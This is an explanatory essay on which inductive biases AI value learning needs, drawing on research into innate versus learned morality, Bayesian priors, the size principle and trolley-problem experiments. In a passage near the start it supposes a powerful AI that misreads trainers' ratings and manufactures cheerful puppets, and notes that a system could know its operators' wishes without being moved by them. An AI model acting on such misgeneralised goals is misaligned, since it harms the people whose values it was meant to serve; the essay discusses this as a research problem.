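# Which Inductive Biases Value Learning Needs: Evidence from the Debate over Innate Morality

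## Why every learner of values needs some bias

Value learning is the effort to get an AI system to acquire human values from evidence such as behaviour, text or feedback, rather than having people write them in by hand. For anything broad, writing them in looks hopeless. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares it with writing down a rule for spotting cats in video, which people fail to do, so they build systems that learn from labelled examples instead. The problem remains open. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, know of no proposal that tackles the whole problem, only of work on separate parts.

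Philosophers and psychologists have argued about a similar problem for much longer. They ask how a child develops a working sense of right and wrong from a few scoldings, and how much of that sense is innate.

Suppose a father scolds his small daughter three times in one afternoon, each time for taking a toy out of another child's hands. She could conclude that she must not take toys, that nobody may take toys and she must not let others do it, or that she must not take toys from friends, since all three children were her friends. All three rules fit the scoldings. They would lead her to act differently only later, when she sees her brother grab a doll or meets a child she doesn't know who has a nice truck. Her father is unlikely to explain which rule he means. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites research on family conversations in which the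 little moral instruction that young children got was mostly "no!" or "don't!".

An AI system that learns from human verdicts must also generalise from examples that fit more than one rule. Suppose people compare pairs of chatbot answers, and three times they prefer the one that declines to explain how to open a neighbour's lock. The system could learn to refuse burglars, to avoid the subject of locks, or to refuse anyone who asks bluntly. Soares describes a more worrying case, in which trainers give high ratings to scenes of happy people and low ratings to scenes of suffering. The simplest pattern in those ratings may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. A powerful system that acted on this pattern might manufacture cheerful puppets, because the trainers never thought to include a puppet with a low rating. Learning from people's behaviour instead of their verdicts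 leaves a similar problem, because many different goals can explain the same behaviour.

### Priors and Bayes' rule

An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer one conclusion over another when the evidence fits both. A learner of values needs one to generalize from the cases it has been taught to new ones. If a rule must either forbid or permit each of ten situations, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible rules. A child who has heard the verdict on three of the situations can eliminate all but 128 rules. Of those, 64 forbid the next situation and 64 permit it. If she gives every remaining rule equal credit, she can only guess about the next situation, and the odds would still be fifty-fifty after nine lessons.

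Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove the general version in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n situations and k possible answers to each, kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit any m observations. For any situation the learner has not yet met, the same number of these rules give each of the k answers. Computer scientists call results like this "no free lunch" theorems.

A prior is an inductive bias stated as a probability for each hypothesis before the learner sees the evidence at hand. Bayes' rule then says how the evidence should change that probability:

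P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, d is the data, P(h) is the prior, and P(d | h) is the probability of seeing d if h were true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses the learner considers, and it only makes the results add up to one.

Suppose two children, Ada and Ben, are weighing a narrow rule ("do not take toys") against a wide one ("do not take toys, and do not let others take them"). Ada initially gives the narrow rule a probability of 80 percent, and Ben gives it 20 percent. Both get the three scoldings, which are equally likely under both rules, so neither child's probabilities change. Then each of them stands by while another child grabs a toy, and the father, who is in the room, does not scold them. Under the narrow rule, his silence is certain. Under the wide rule, he should have scolded them but might have missed what happened, so suppose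 the probability of silence is 25 percent.

| Probability of the narrow rule | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 80% | 20% |
| After three scoldings | 80% | 20% |
| After one silence | 94% | 50% |
| After two silences | 98% | 80% |

After one silence, Ada is nearly sure and Ben has no idea, although they have the same evidence and both calculate correctly. After a second silence, their beliefs are much closer. Priors matter most when evidence is scarce, as it usually is in a child's moral education, and enough further cases can outweigh a bad prior. The exception is a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero.

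People also seem to start with a bias. Partington and colleagues invented an island with two groups and showed participants four members of one group breaking an unknown rule about clothing. They then compared the participants' answers with a model that began with equal priors for "this rule covers one group" and "this rule covers everyone". When the four rule-breakers came from a group that made up a fifth of the island, the model put the chance that the rule covered the other group at 0.1 percent. The model favors narrow rules because of the size principle, which says that the narrowest hypothesis that fits the evidence gains most from each further example. Adults applied the rule to the other group 28 percent of the time, and children aged five to eight 52 percent of the time. This gap points to a starting preference for rules that cover everyone, though Partington and colleagues leave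 open whether people hold this preference as a prior or give the broader rule a bonus afterwards.

### Concepts, rankings and motives

Ranking hypotheses is the job that Bayes' rule makes visible, but a learner of values needs help with two others.

A learner of values needs concepts from which to build its hypotheses. The rule against taking toys is about somebody doing something on purpose to somebody else's toy. A learner with no concept of an agent, an intention, a cause or a harm could not state the rule, let alone find it probable. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases* gives the example of toy blocks that differ in size, colour and shape, where only shape determines whether a block stands firmly on a table. If a designer lets the learner's hypotheses mention only size and colour, the learner cannot form the correct hypothesis, which amounts to giving that hypothesis a prior of zero.

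A learner of values also needs a motive to act on what it learns. A child can know that a toy is off limits and take it anyway. Soares observes that humans understand that natural selection made sex pleasant because it led to reproduction, yet feel no duty to give up contraceptives. A machine could likewise know exactly what its operators want and have no motive to do it. Something in its construction has to make that knowledge guide its choices.

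In practice, a learner can do one of these jobs without doing the others, and treating them as one job causes much confusion. Evidence that babies notice intentions bears on which concepts they have, but does not show that they favour one moral rule over another. A chatbot that answers moral questions sensibly has shown that it can use the concepts and rank the options, but its answers are rather weak evidence of what it would do with power.

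### Where a bias comes from

Some biases come from a learner's design. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that untrained GPT-type networks, with random internal settings, were already biased toward number sequences with a simple pattern. They accept the no free lunch theorems but think people draw the wrong conclusion from them. They argue that real data are far simpler than a random draw from all possible data, so one general bias toward simplicity can help a learner across many subjects.

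It is harder to say how much that preference for simplicity would help a learner of values. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe things. "Do not take toys" and "keep toy-taking to a minimum" are about equally short in English, but they conflict whenever taking one toy would prevent two other thefts. In Soares's puppet example, the simple answer is wrong. Developers also can't just look up which biases they have built in. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists inductive bias among its research subjects and describes AI development without an effective theory of training as trial and error.

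Other biases are learned priors, which a learner acquires on earlier tasks and brings to a new one. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, for example, reports that people who had just learned three rules about consequences expected the next rule to be about consequences too.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that not all bias can come from experience in this way, since learning which biases work is itself a learning problem and the same counting applies to it. Any chain of learned biases must therefore start from one that was not learned. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Imagine an endless population of creatures, each wired to answer any number from 0 to 18 with some number in the same range, with every possible wiring equally common. On each of three days the creatures face one number, and only those that repeat it back survive. On the fourth day they face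 a new number, and the survivors do no better than chance, because every possible answer to it is still equally common among them. Real evolution avoided this problem, on their account, because simple mechanisms arise more often than complicated ones, so the possible wirings were never equally common to begin with.

The remaining source is the selection of examples, which is easy to overlook because it happens outside the learner. The father scolded his daughter only over friends' toys because only friends had come to play. Trainers leave puppets out of their examples. Selection can also help if the learner takes into account that a teacher chose the examples. When a teacher lists what is forbidden, a sensible pupil infers that the rest is allowed.

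### Nativism, empiricism and two trolley stories

Moral nativism is the view that some structure specific to morality is innate. Moral empiricism is the view that people learn moral rules and distinctions with abilities they also use to learn other things, such as what words mean. In *Rational rules*, Nichols gives an empiricist account based on general-purpose statistical learning. He opposes nativists such as Susan Dwyer, Gilbert Harman and John Mikhail, who argue from the poverty of the stimulus, claiming that children end up knowing more than their evidence could have taught them.

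A trait is innate if learning did not produce it. It need not be present at birth. Nobody learns to grow adult teeth, for example, but they appear years later. An innate trait need not be permanent either. Babies dislike bitter tastes, but many grow up to drink black coffee. Even empiricists must accept that some of the mind is innate, because, as the ten situations showed, a mind with no innate endowment would learn nothing. They disagree with nativists about whether any of that endowment is specific to morality.

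According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner held that suitable rewards could bring people to judge virtually anything right or wrong, while the biologist E. O. Wilson explained nearly all of morality by evolution. Since the early 2000s, most researchers have given both biology and culture a role, but they still have to work out what each contributes.

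Much of the argument depends on two distinctions that most adults draw but few could explain. One is between doing and allowing. Nichols calls a rule act-based if it forbids producing an outcome but does not forbid letting it happen. Promise-keeping seems to work like this. If breaking your promise would somehow stop five strangers from breaking theirs, you must still keep it under an act-based rule, whereas you must break it under a rule to minimise broken promises.

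The other distinction is between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives the schoolroom example of making a classmate cry to create a diversion versus setting off the fire alarm and making a classmate cry in the process. Philosophers usually discuss the distinction through two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track. In the switch case, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man, although one person dies and five live in both cases.

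The means principle can explain this pattern. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The man on the bridge is the means of stopping the trolley, while the person on the side track plays no part in saving anyone. The difference between doing and allowing cannot explain the pattern, because both stories involve doing something.

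But a learner who had heard only these two verdicts would face the same problem as the girl with the toys, because both "do not use people as means" and "do not kill people with your bare hands" fit them. Parents do not explicitly teach their children which rule is right. If children still tend to settle on the same one, some bias must lead them to it, and nativists and empiricists disagree about what that bias is.

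### Children and language models

Language models provide a new kind of evidence in this old dispute. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the network guesses the next word of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next word a little more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions. The resulting model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) notes that it may follow the question with another question, because questions in its training data often appear one after another.

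Fine-tuning turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers continue the next-word training on a much smaller collection of dialogues in which the assistant answers well. They commonly then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people mark the better of two candidate answers and the training rewards the model for producing the kind of answer they prefer. So pretraining gives the model a learned prior, someone selected the example dialogues, and the pairwise choices are judgments that fit several rules at once.

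Comparing a model with a child is useful but has several weaknesses. A model learns from far more words than a child, who at 20,000 words a day would hear fewer than 40 million by the age of five. Its reading can also include statutes, sermons, advice columns and philosophy papers on trolley problems. If a model masters a moral distinction, that shows the distinction can be learned from all that text, but not whether a child could learn it from "no!" and "don't!". May suggests a more direct test for children: if AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions children are in, which are nothing like ordinary pretraining, that might count against Nichols.

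A child also has a body. She knows what it is like to have a toy snatched away, she sees the other child cry, and she depends on the goodwill of the adults around her, whereas a language model gets text and ratings. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that what people find obviously good or bad is not obvious to a machine, which needs specific criteria to tell good from bad.

Ebtekar and colleagues treat evolution as a learner with billions of years of experience. On that view, a child's innate biases are a sort of prior that the species has learned. Pretraining and fine-tuning don't correspond well to evolution and childhood, because natural selection acted on our ancestors' survival and reproduction, while pretraining optimizes a model's guesses about text. Language models also may not settle the debate over innate morality, because people wrote most of that text with whatever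 innate moral structure they have. A model could pick up the results of a human bias from their writing without having the bias itself, so its good answers are compatible with nativism about the people it learned from.

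## The case for an innate moral grammar

The most detailed nativist account of moral learning starts from a comparison with language. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared the sense of justice to a native speaker's sense of grammar. Speakers can usually tell at once whether a sentence is well formed, but the rules needed to reproduce their judgments go far beyond the ones they remember from school. Rawls thought that justice is probably similar, and that a correct account of people's moral capacities would need principles that nobody cites in everyday life.

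Rawls only sketched this idea. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Susan Dwyer later defended versions of it, and the legal scholar John Mikhail turned it into a formal model. *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) argues that all humans have a moral faculty that judges actions by their causes and consequences, and that researchers should study it the way linguists study grammar.

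Hauser and colleagues illustrate Noam Chomsky's reasoning with the English verb "is". Speakers shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but they never shorten "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Nobody teaches children this restriction. Hauser and colleagues say young children still never get it wrong, and attribute this to an innate principle that the shortened verb is too small a sound to stand without a word after it.

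Chomsky calls the full set of such principles universal grammar. It makes language learnable by ruling out most of the languages a child might otherwise consider. In Bayesian terms, a language that breaks an innate principle has a prior probability of zero. The child therefore needs far less evidence, but she could never learn a language that broke the principle.

A moral grammar would be a set of unconscious principles that turns a description of an act into a judgment of whether the act is permissible. The usual reason for thinking that people have one is that they can judge acts they have never come across. There is no limit to the number of such acts, and a finite mind can't hold a separate answer for each, so people must have some compact set of principles. This seems right, but it leaves open where the principles came from. They could have been learned, just as a schoolchild learns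 a method in class that lets her add any two numbers, including pairs that nobody has ever added.

### From a story to a verdict

Mikhail gives his fullest account of the recipe in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). Trolley stories leave out much of what people need to judge them, usually including what the agent intends. Mikhail therefore supposes that people first unconsciously convert a story into a structured description and then apply rules to the description. Phelan's review of the book explains the conversion step by step.

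People first put the events in order of time. From that order and their background knowledge, they work out which events cause which. They then mark the effects as good or bad, counting a death as bad and a rescue from death as good. Next they work out what the agent intends. They presume that he means well unless the story suggests otherwise, so they take the good effect to be his goal. Events on the causal path from his bodily movement to the goal are means, and events that branch off the path are side effects. Finally, they check whether any of these events is a recognised wrong, such as a homicide or a battery. Mikhail takes his definition of battery from the law, as touching people without their express, implied or hypothetical consent.

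The finished description has the shape of a tree. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) takes this idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. For example, an agent turns a trolley by throwing a switch, and saves five people by turning the trolley, so each further description of what he does builds on an earlier one.

Only a few rules apply to the tree. Mikhail calls them deontic rules because they concern what people may or must do. They include prohibitions of intentional battery and intentional homicide. The Rescue Principle forbids leaving people to die when saving them would be easy and safe. The Principle of Natural Liberty permits anything that no rule forbids. The principle of double effect, a fuller version of the means principle, allows an otherwise prohibited act if the agent intends the good effects and not the bad ones, the good outweighs the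 bad, and no morally better option is available.

In the stories Mikhail gave participants, Hank throws the switch and Ian pushes someone off the footbridge.

| | Switch case (Hank) | Footbridge case (Ian) |
|---|---|---|
| Path to the good effect | Hank throws the switch, the trolley turns, the five live | Ian pushes the man, the man falls, the trolley hits him and slows, the five live |
| Goal | Saving the five | Saving the five |
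| Means | Throwing a switch, turning a trolley | Touching the man, throwing him off the bridge, making the trolley hit him |
| Side effects | A battery and a homicide on the side track | The man's death |
| Rule that settles the case | Double effect permits the act | The ban on intentional battery forbids it |

The two analyses look much the same up to the goal but differ in the role of the trolley's collision with the one man, which is a side effect for Hank and a means for Ian.

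Strictly speaking, the man's death is not one of Ian's means, because the man's body would slow the trolley even if he survived. A rule against intentional killing would therefore not prohibit Ian's act, which is why the concept of battery matters so much in the model. Ian intentionally commits three batteries, each as a means to the rescue.

Participants overwhelmingly agreed with both verdicts, and only 10 percent thought Ian's push was permissible. They agreed much less about two stories that test the means principle more closely. In both, the agent can send the trolley onto a side track that later rejoins the main one. In Ned's story, a heavy man is trapped on the side track, and his body would slow the trolley enough for the five to escape. In Oscar's, a large object would slow the trolley, and a man is trapped in front of it. Ned would be using the man as a means, while Oscar would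 kill him only as a side effect, so the model forbids Ned's act and permits Oscar's. Participants' judgments differed in the same direction, but not by much, with 48 percent considering Ned's act permissible and 62 percent Oscar's.

Mikhail treats the majority answer in each story as the considered judgment that shows people's underlying competence. Phelan objects that this turns two rather similar patterns of response into a clear yes and a clear no, exactly where the model needs them. Speakers of a language hardly ever split 52 to 48 over whether a sentence is grammatical. Demont (2013), in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, adds that the same psychologists build the theory and decide which judgments count as evidence. Unless they choose that evidence independently of the theory, no result can count against it.

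Mikhail's defence is that every science of the mind has to idealise. Linguists set aside what people say when tired or distracted, and Rawls likewise wanted to study only judgments that reflect people's moral competence. Excluding some judgments is reasonable if researchers can say beforehand what distorts them, but nothing in Ned's story obviously distracts the 48 percent. The 14-point gap between the stories is decent evidence that people care about the difference between means and side effects, but weak evidence that they have a rule that settles such cases.

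### The principles people follow and the ones they state

Linguists distinguish what speakers know how to do from what they can explain, and defenders of moral grammar make the same distinction. A person's operative principles produce her judgments, while her expressed principles are the ones she gives when asked to justify those judgments. This approach broke with the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who had studied moral development largely through the reasons children gave, a method Hauser and colleagues liken to trying to find out how a child uses "is" by asking her for the rule.

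In three experiments, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke asked 125 men and women aged 18 to 60 whether various acts were permissible. The participants' judgments were widely shared among both men and women, and fitted the predictions from the act trees. The principles they gave as reasons varied widely, and none explained their judgments. Small changes in a story's wording could shift their intuitions, which often puzzled them. The published account is one page long and gives no percentages, so it establishes the pattern but not its strength.

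Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested whether people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, and harm with physical contact more harshly than harm without it. On a website, 332 people read 32 short stories and rated what the main character did on a scale where 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. Most of the stories formed pairs that differed in a single feature, with six pairs for each of the three comparisons. Ratings differed significantly in the expected direction in 17 of the 18 pairs, and the exception was a contact pair.

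The switch and footbridge cases differ both in whether the victim is used as a means and in whether the agent pushes him. Some of these stories vary the two features separately. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts a runaway boxcar and, as a side effect, drops a man into its new path. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of the boxcar so that his body will slow it. Frank does the same by pushing the man with his own hands. The average rating fell by 0.50 points from Dennis to Evan, when the man became a means, and by another 1.07 points from Evan to Frank, when only the push was added. About two thirds of the total drop therefore came from physical contact.

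Mikhail's own results support the same conclusion. Participants were more likely to allow Victor to drop the man off the footbridge with a switch (37 percent) than to allow Ian to push him (10 percent), although both men use the victim as a means. Mikhail can say that Victor commits two batteries and Ian three, since Ian also touches the man. Phelan finds it implausible that ordinary people think of the touch as a separate wrong that Ian knowingly commits. Without that assumption, the model can't explain the gap. The rival rule that fits the two classic trolley verdicts, "Do not kill people with your bare hands", describes a good part of what people respond to. The means principle still has support, because all six pairs that tested it showed a significant difference.

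Cushman and colleagues then asked participants to justify their ratings. They showed each person up to five pairs of stories, side by side, in which that person's ratings had followed one of the three principles. They analysed 526 answers, counting an answer as sufficient if it mentioned a real difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. Participants gave sufficient answers 81 percent of the time for actions and omissions and 60 percent of the time for physical contact, but only 32 percent of the time for means and side effects.

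In the other answers about means and side effects, people struggled to explain their ratings. In 22 percent, participants said they were unsure how to justify their ratings or unable to do so. In 17 percent, they denied any moral difference between two stories they had just rated differently. In 29 percent, they said they must have clicked the wrong button, or they relied on facts that were not in the story. An answer could fall into more than one of these categories. The low score is more striking because a quarter of the sample had studied moral philosophy.

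These results support the idea of hidden principles for one distinction but count against it for the distinction between actions and omissions. Most people can explain why they judge actions more harshly than omissions, so parents could in principle teach that distinction in words. Cushman and colleagues accept that participants may have worked out the explanation only when asked for it. They also deliberately use "principle" to mean any factor that reliably changes people's judgments, and assume nothing about the mechanism behind it, so their experiment doesn't show that people mentally represent actions as Mikhail's trees.

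### The poverty of the stimulus

Mikhail and colleagues move quickly from hidden principles to innate ones. Because people have no conscious access to some of their operative principles, they argue, one generation can't be explicitly teaching them to the next. They propose that the principles grow out of an innate faculty instead. Written out in full, the poverty of the stimulus argument has more steps:

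1. People's moral judgments follow certain principles, such as the means principle.
2. The evidence that children get about right and wrong fits many other principles equally well.
3. Nobody tells children which principle is correct, because most adults could not state it.
4. Learners with no bias specific to morality would therefore settle on different principles, or on none.
5. Nearly all children settle on the same principles.
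6. So children have a bias specific to morality that they did not learn.

The trolley experiments are mainly evidence about which principles people follow and whether they can state them. For the means principle, the evidence on both points is fairly good, but explicit teaching remains a possible explanation. Double effect has a long history in Catholic moral theology, and Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili (2018), in *Are Trolley Dilemma Judgement Mechanisms Evolutionary Adaptations?*, considers whether Catholics may have learned it through instruction. Such instruction could hardly explain why people who never received it make the same judgments, but it might have influenced them indirectly if it shaped law and everyday talk.

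It is much harder to say what evidence children get. A child's lessons may consist mostly of "no!" and "don't!", but she also watches adults accept some excuses and reject others. She hears that her brother is in trouble because he did it on purpose, and that she isn't in trouble because she only bumped into the vase. Hauser and colleagues consider it an open question whether a child's surroundings give her enough information to construct a moral grammar. They say that judgments about fairness and harm would favour the analogy with language if those judgments appeared without teaching or learning by observation. So at this point the argument rests on something its defenders have not yet shown.

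The most vulnerable step is the claim that a learner with no bias specific to morality would fail. Hauser and colleagues illustrate operative knowledge, which people use but can't express, with a baseball player who runs to the right spot to catch a fly ball without being able to state the calculation that gets him there. But players get better at catching through practice, and nobody would conclude that the rules for catching baseballs are innate. Someone who can't state a principle isn't repeating a rule she was taught in words, but she may still have learned it. Nichols's empiricist account relies on this possibility.

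The nativists' strongest argument is that moral learning often lacks the immediate, unambiguous feedback a player gets when he catches or misses a ball. A child who has adopted the wrong moral principle might go years without meeting a case that exposes it, and few children will ever see someone choose between pushing a man and letting five people die.

The step about agreement among children depends on evidence from children, and Hauser's international survey of adults bears on it only indirectly. The trolley experiments can't settle how anyone acquired a principle, because a model could predict every judgment adults make without showing whether they inherited the rules or learned them. Phelan thinks Mikhail's book has a substantial gap because it never assesses the poverty of the stimulus argument for morality. Mikhail answers that researchers must establish what people know before they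 can ask how they acquired it. Phelan replies that linguists could see that the argument about language was strong long before they had a full grammar, and that studies of how children develop might help show what adults know.

Demont makes the same point about the concept of battery, which must be either innate or absorbed from society. If it is innate, it is hard to imagine how anyone would verify that a small child grasps the idea of touching people without their hypothetical consent. If people absorb it, their judgment against Ian depends on a learned concept. Mikhail could say that lawyers have sharpened a rough idea that children already have, but he would then need to show that this rough idea is innate and still precise enough to produce the right verdicts.

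### Principles and parameters

If everyone were born with the same fixed moral rules, it would be puzzling that moralities differ so much. Hauser and colleagues borrow a solution from Chomsky's account of why languages differ. On that account, children are born with universal principles, some of which have parameters, like switches with a few possible settings. The speech a child hears sets the parameters for language, and the surrounding culture would set them for morality.

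This would make learning very fast. Suppose human moralities differed only in three two-way switches, so that there were eight possible moralities. If each lesson revealed a different switch, a child would know the verdict on every act after three lessons, including acts nobody had mentioned to her. After three lessons, the learner with no bias still had 128 rules to choose from, even with only ten situations to judge.

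Hauser and colleagues use the example of killing, which all cultures generally forbid but many, perhaps all, allow in some cases. They cite killings over adultery, which custom assigned to the wife's relatives in some societies and to the husband in the historical American South. But a society could assign that role to anybody or to nobody. The moral grammar therefore seems to leave the role open for children to learn from experience, rather than limit it to a few fixed options.

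In linguistics, a parameter is most convincing when one setting explains several features of a language. English puts verbs before their objects and prepositions before their nouns, while Japanese reverses both orders. A moral parameter would similarly need to explain several moral views, so that researchers could use a culture's view of one kind of killing to predict its view of something else. Hauser and colleagues ask whether such parameters exist, and whether adults learn a foreign culture's morality as laboriously as they learn a second language, which would be a useful test. *Moral Nativism* (2017) concludes that there is little evidence for a principles-and-parameters model of moral judgment, but it takes the ease with which people learn moral rules as a sign that the brain is somehow prepared for them.

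### Where morality may differ from language

Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob made the best-known attack on the analogy in 2007. *Le langage et son acquisition* (2008), a report on the Paris seminar that led to their article, grants that moral intuitions are partly automatic, inaccessible to introspection and biologically determined, but objects that they also interact deeply with a person's beliefs, which depend on that person's place in society.

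Judgments about grammar are easier to separate from beliefs about the world than moral judgments are. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense, yet English speakers can tell that it is grammatical whatever they believe about ideas or colours. But someone who thinks that a cow carries the soul of an ancestor will judge its slaughter differently from someone who thinks it is livestock.

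Mikhail's model offers an answer to this. People use background knowledge when they convert a story into causes and effects, so two people can apply identical rules and still disagree because they started from different beliefs. The person who believes the cow is an ancestor may simply be applying the ban on homicide. This preserves the idea of shared rules, but the more these beliefs explain people's judgments, the less remains for a separate moral faculty to explain. It is also hard to reconcile with *The Linguistic Analogy*, which reports evidence that moral judgments come from a dedicated faculty and are largely immune to context.

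Another challenge is that emotion may explain these judgments without a grammar. As Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili recounts, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains in 2001 and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when they considered dilemmas like the footbridge case than when they considered ones like the switch case. Perhaps people reject the push because the thought of it alarms them. Hauser and colleagues reply that something must trigger the emotion. Before people can feel horror at what Ian does, they must recognize that he acted intentionally and that a man suffered as a result. The weak form of their view claims only that this analysis comes before any emotion or reasoning, while the strong form adds that the analysis alone produces the judgment and emotion follows. Greene's result is compatible with both forms because brain activity during a dilemma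 doesn't reveal whether the analysis or the emotion came first.

### What a designer would build in

A designer who accepted the case for moral grammar would build into a value learner a way to represent acts as trees of causes, effects and intentions, and a small set of rules to apply to those trees. The system would learn the rest from data, including how the world works and which exceptions its users recognise. In the earlier example, a chatbot should not explain how to open a neighbour's lock. If it represented each request as part of an act, with an agent, an intention and a possible victim, it could form the rule "do not help burglars" straight away. It would also be less likely to conclude that the problem was how bluntly the question was asked, since an act tree does not represent tone.

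The case for building in the representation is better than the case for building in the rules. People's judgments respond to intentions and to the difference between means and side effects, so a learner needs concepts for both. The case for the rules depends on the weakest steps of the poverty of the stimulus argument. A designer who built in the rules anyway could give them a high prior probability, but not certainty, so that evidence could still correct them.

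Even the representation would take more work than the trolley cases suggest. Phelan points out that under Mikhail's provisional definition, a child who hits a ball for the first time and breaks a neighbour's window has knowingly broken it. Mikhail avoids the problem by assuming that the people in his stories know what their actions will cause. A machine that watches real people can't assume this, so it would have to work out what each of them knew.

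A moral grammar also would not give the machine a reason to behave well. On the strong form of the view that Hauser and colleagues describe, switching off a person's emotional circuits would leave her moral judgments normal but seriously disturb her behaviour. A system with only the trees and the rules could similarly make normal moral judgments and still behave badly.

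## The case for learning moral rules by general statistics

Shaun Nichols agrees with the nativists that children end up with moral rules subtler than anything adults tell them, and that they do so from little evidence. In *Rational Rules* (2021), he argues that this evidence is still enough, because children draw strong statistical conclusions from it using abilities they also use in other subjects. He therefore rejects one step in the poverty of the stimulus argument, the claim that a learner with no bias specific to morality would fail to learn such rules.

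On this account, children get most of their evidence from what adults say. A rat learns to avoid one corner of its cage by getting shocked there, but a parent who wants a child to respect her elders can tell her to. According to May, Nichols thinks only a sadist would rely on reward and punishment instead. But a child who has heard "don't take toys" still has to work out how far the rule extends, since adults rarely say.

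### The size principle

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who secretly picks either a four-sided or a ten-sided die and rolls 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1. Either die could produce these numbers, but almost anyone would bet on the four-sided one, because the ten-sided die would have had to roll 4 or lower eight times in a row. Each roll had a probability of 1/4 with the four-sided die and 1/10 with the ten-sided die, so the eight rolls favour the four-sided die by (10/4)⁸, or about 1,500 to 1.

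A moral rule can take the place of the die, with the acts that violate it in place of the numbers. Let |h| be the number of cases that a hypothesis h covers. If h is the true rule and each example is a random draw from those cases, any particular example has a probability of 1/|h|, and a series of n independent examples has a probability of (1/|h|)ⁿ. If even one example falls outside h, the probability is zero. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior and then divides by a sum that is the same for every hypothesis. So for all hypotheses that fit the data:

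P(h | d) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Under this relation, called the size principle, the advantage of the narrower hypothesis grows exponentially with the number of examples.

In the toy example, suppose the narrow rule ("do not take toys") covers 100 possible violations and the wide rule ("do not take toys, and do not let others take them") covers 200. Three scoldings for taking toys have a probability of (1/100)³ under the narrow rule and (1/200)³ under the wide one, so they favour the narrow rule by 2³, or 8 to 1. Ten such scoldings would favour it 1,024 to 1. Nobody has to count the possible violations, because only the ratio of the two totals matters. A child who at first thought the wide rule four times as likely would, after three scoldings, think the narrow one twice as likely.

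Children seem to reason like this about words. In *Learning Moral Rules* (2018), the philosopher Theresa Lopez, who worked on the 2016 paper with Nichols, describes a word-learning study of three- and four-year-olds. The children applied a new word to dogs in general when they heard it used for one Dalmatian, but only to Dalmatians when they heard it used for three. If the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians.

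### When the examples are not a random draw

The calculation assumes that the learner takes the examples to be random, independent draws from the violations of the true rule, as Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) state in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*. A scolding is a different kind of evidence if the father is only responding to whatever his daughter happened to do.

This is why three scoldings did not help Ada and Ben choose between these two rules. Both rules predict a scolding whenever a child takes a toy. The size principle adds that, under the wide rule, some of the scoldings should have been for standing by. That inference is fair if the child often stood by while her father was watching. If she never had the chance to stand by, she can learn nothing from the lack of such scoldings.

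A skewed sample can also mislead. If friends make up half the children the daughter knows, and all her guests that afternoon were friends, the size principle favours "do not take toys from friends" over "do not take toys from anyone" by 8 to 1. A learner who knew that the examples involved only friends because no one else was visiting would ignore this preference.

The case therefore depends heavily on what children hear. May reports that Nichols relies on a corpus of recorded conversations, which suggests that adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. Independent recordings of British mothers over six months suggest the same. *Mothers’ social regulatory language to young children in family settings* found that a quarter of what the mothers said to their two-year-olds and their four- to five-year-olds regulated social conduct, most commonly through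 plain commands. Children evidently hear plenty about rules. It is much harder to establish whether the commands resemble a random sample of what the rules forbid, and neither set of recordings does so.

### Doing, allowing and harming as a means

The distinction between doing and allowing is the easiest for the theory to explain. The promises a child breaks herself are a subset of the broken promises she could have prevented, so a rule against breaking promises is narrower than a rule against allowing them to be broken. As long as adults correct only what the child herself does, the size principle favours the narrower rule, and she can learn it without being told that allowing is different. Nichols and colleagues propose this as the reason children read rules more narrowly than a utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences.

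In Lopez's example, adults may scold a child more harshly for taking another child's cookie than for failing to share his own, although the other child goes without a cookie either way. A child who sees a few such contrasts in different settings could learn a general distinction between acts and omissions.

Nichols treats the means principle in the same way. The harms people bring about intentionally are a subset of the harms they knowingly bring about. If a child hears people scolded only for intended harm, the evidence supports "do not harm people intentionally" more than "do not do anything that you know will harm people".

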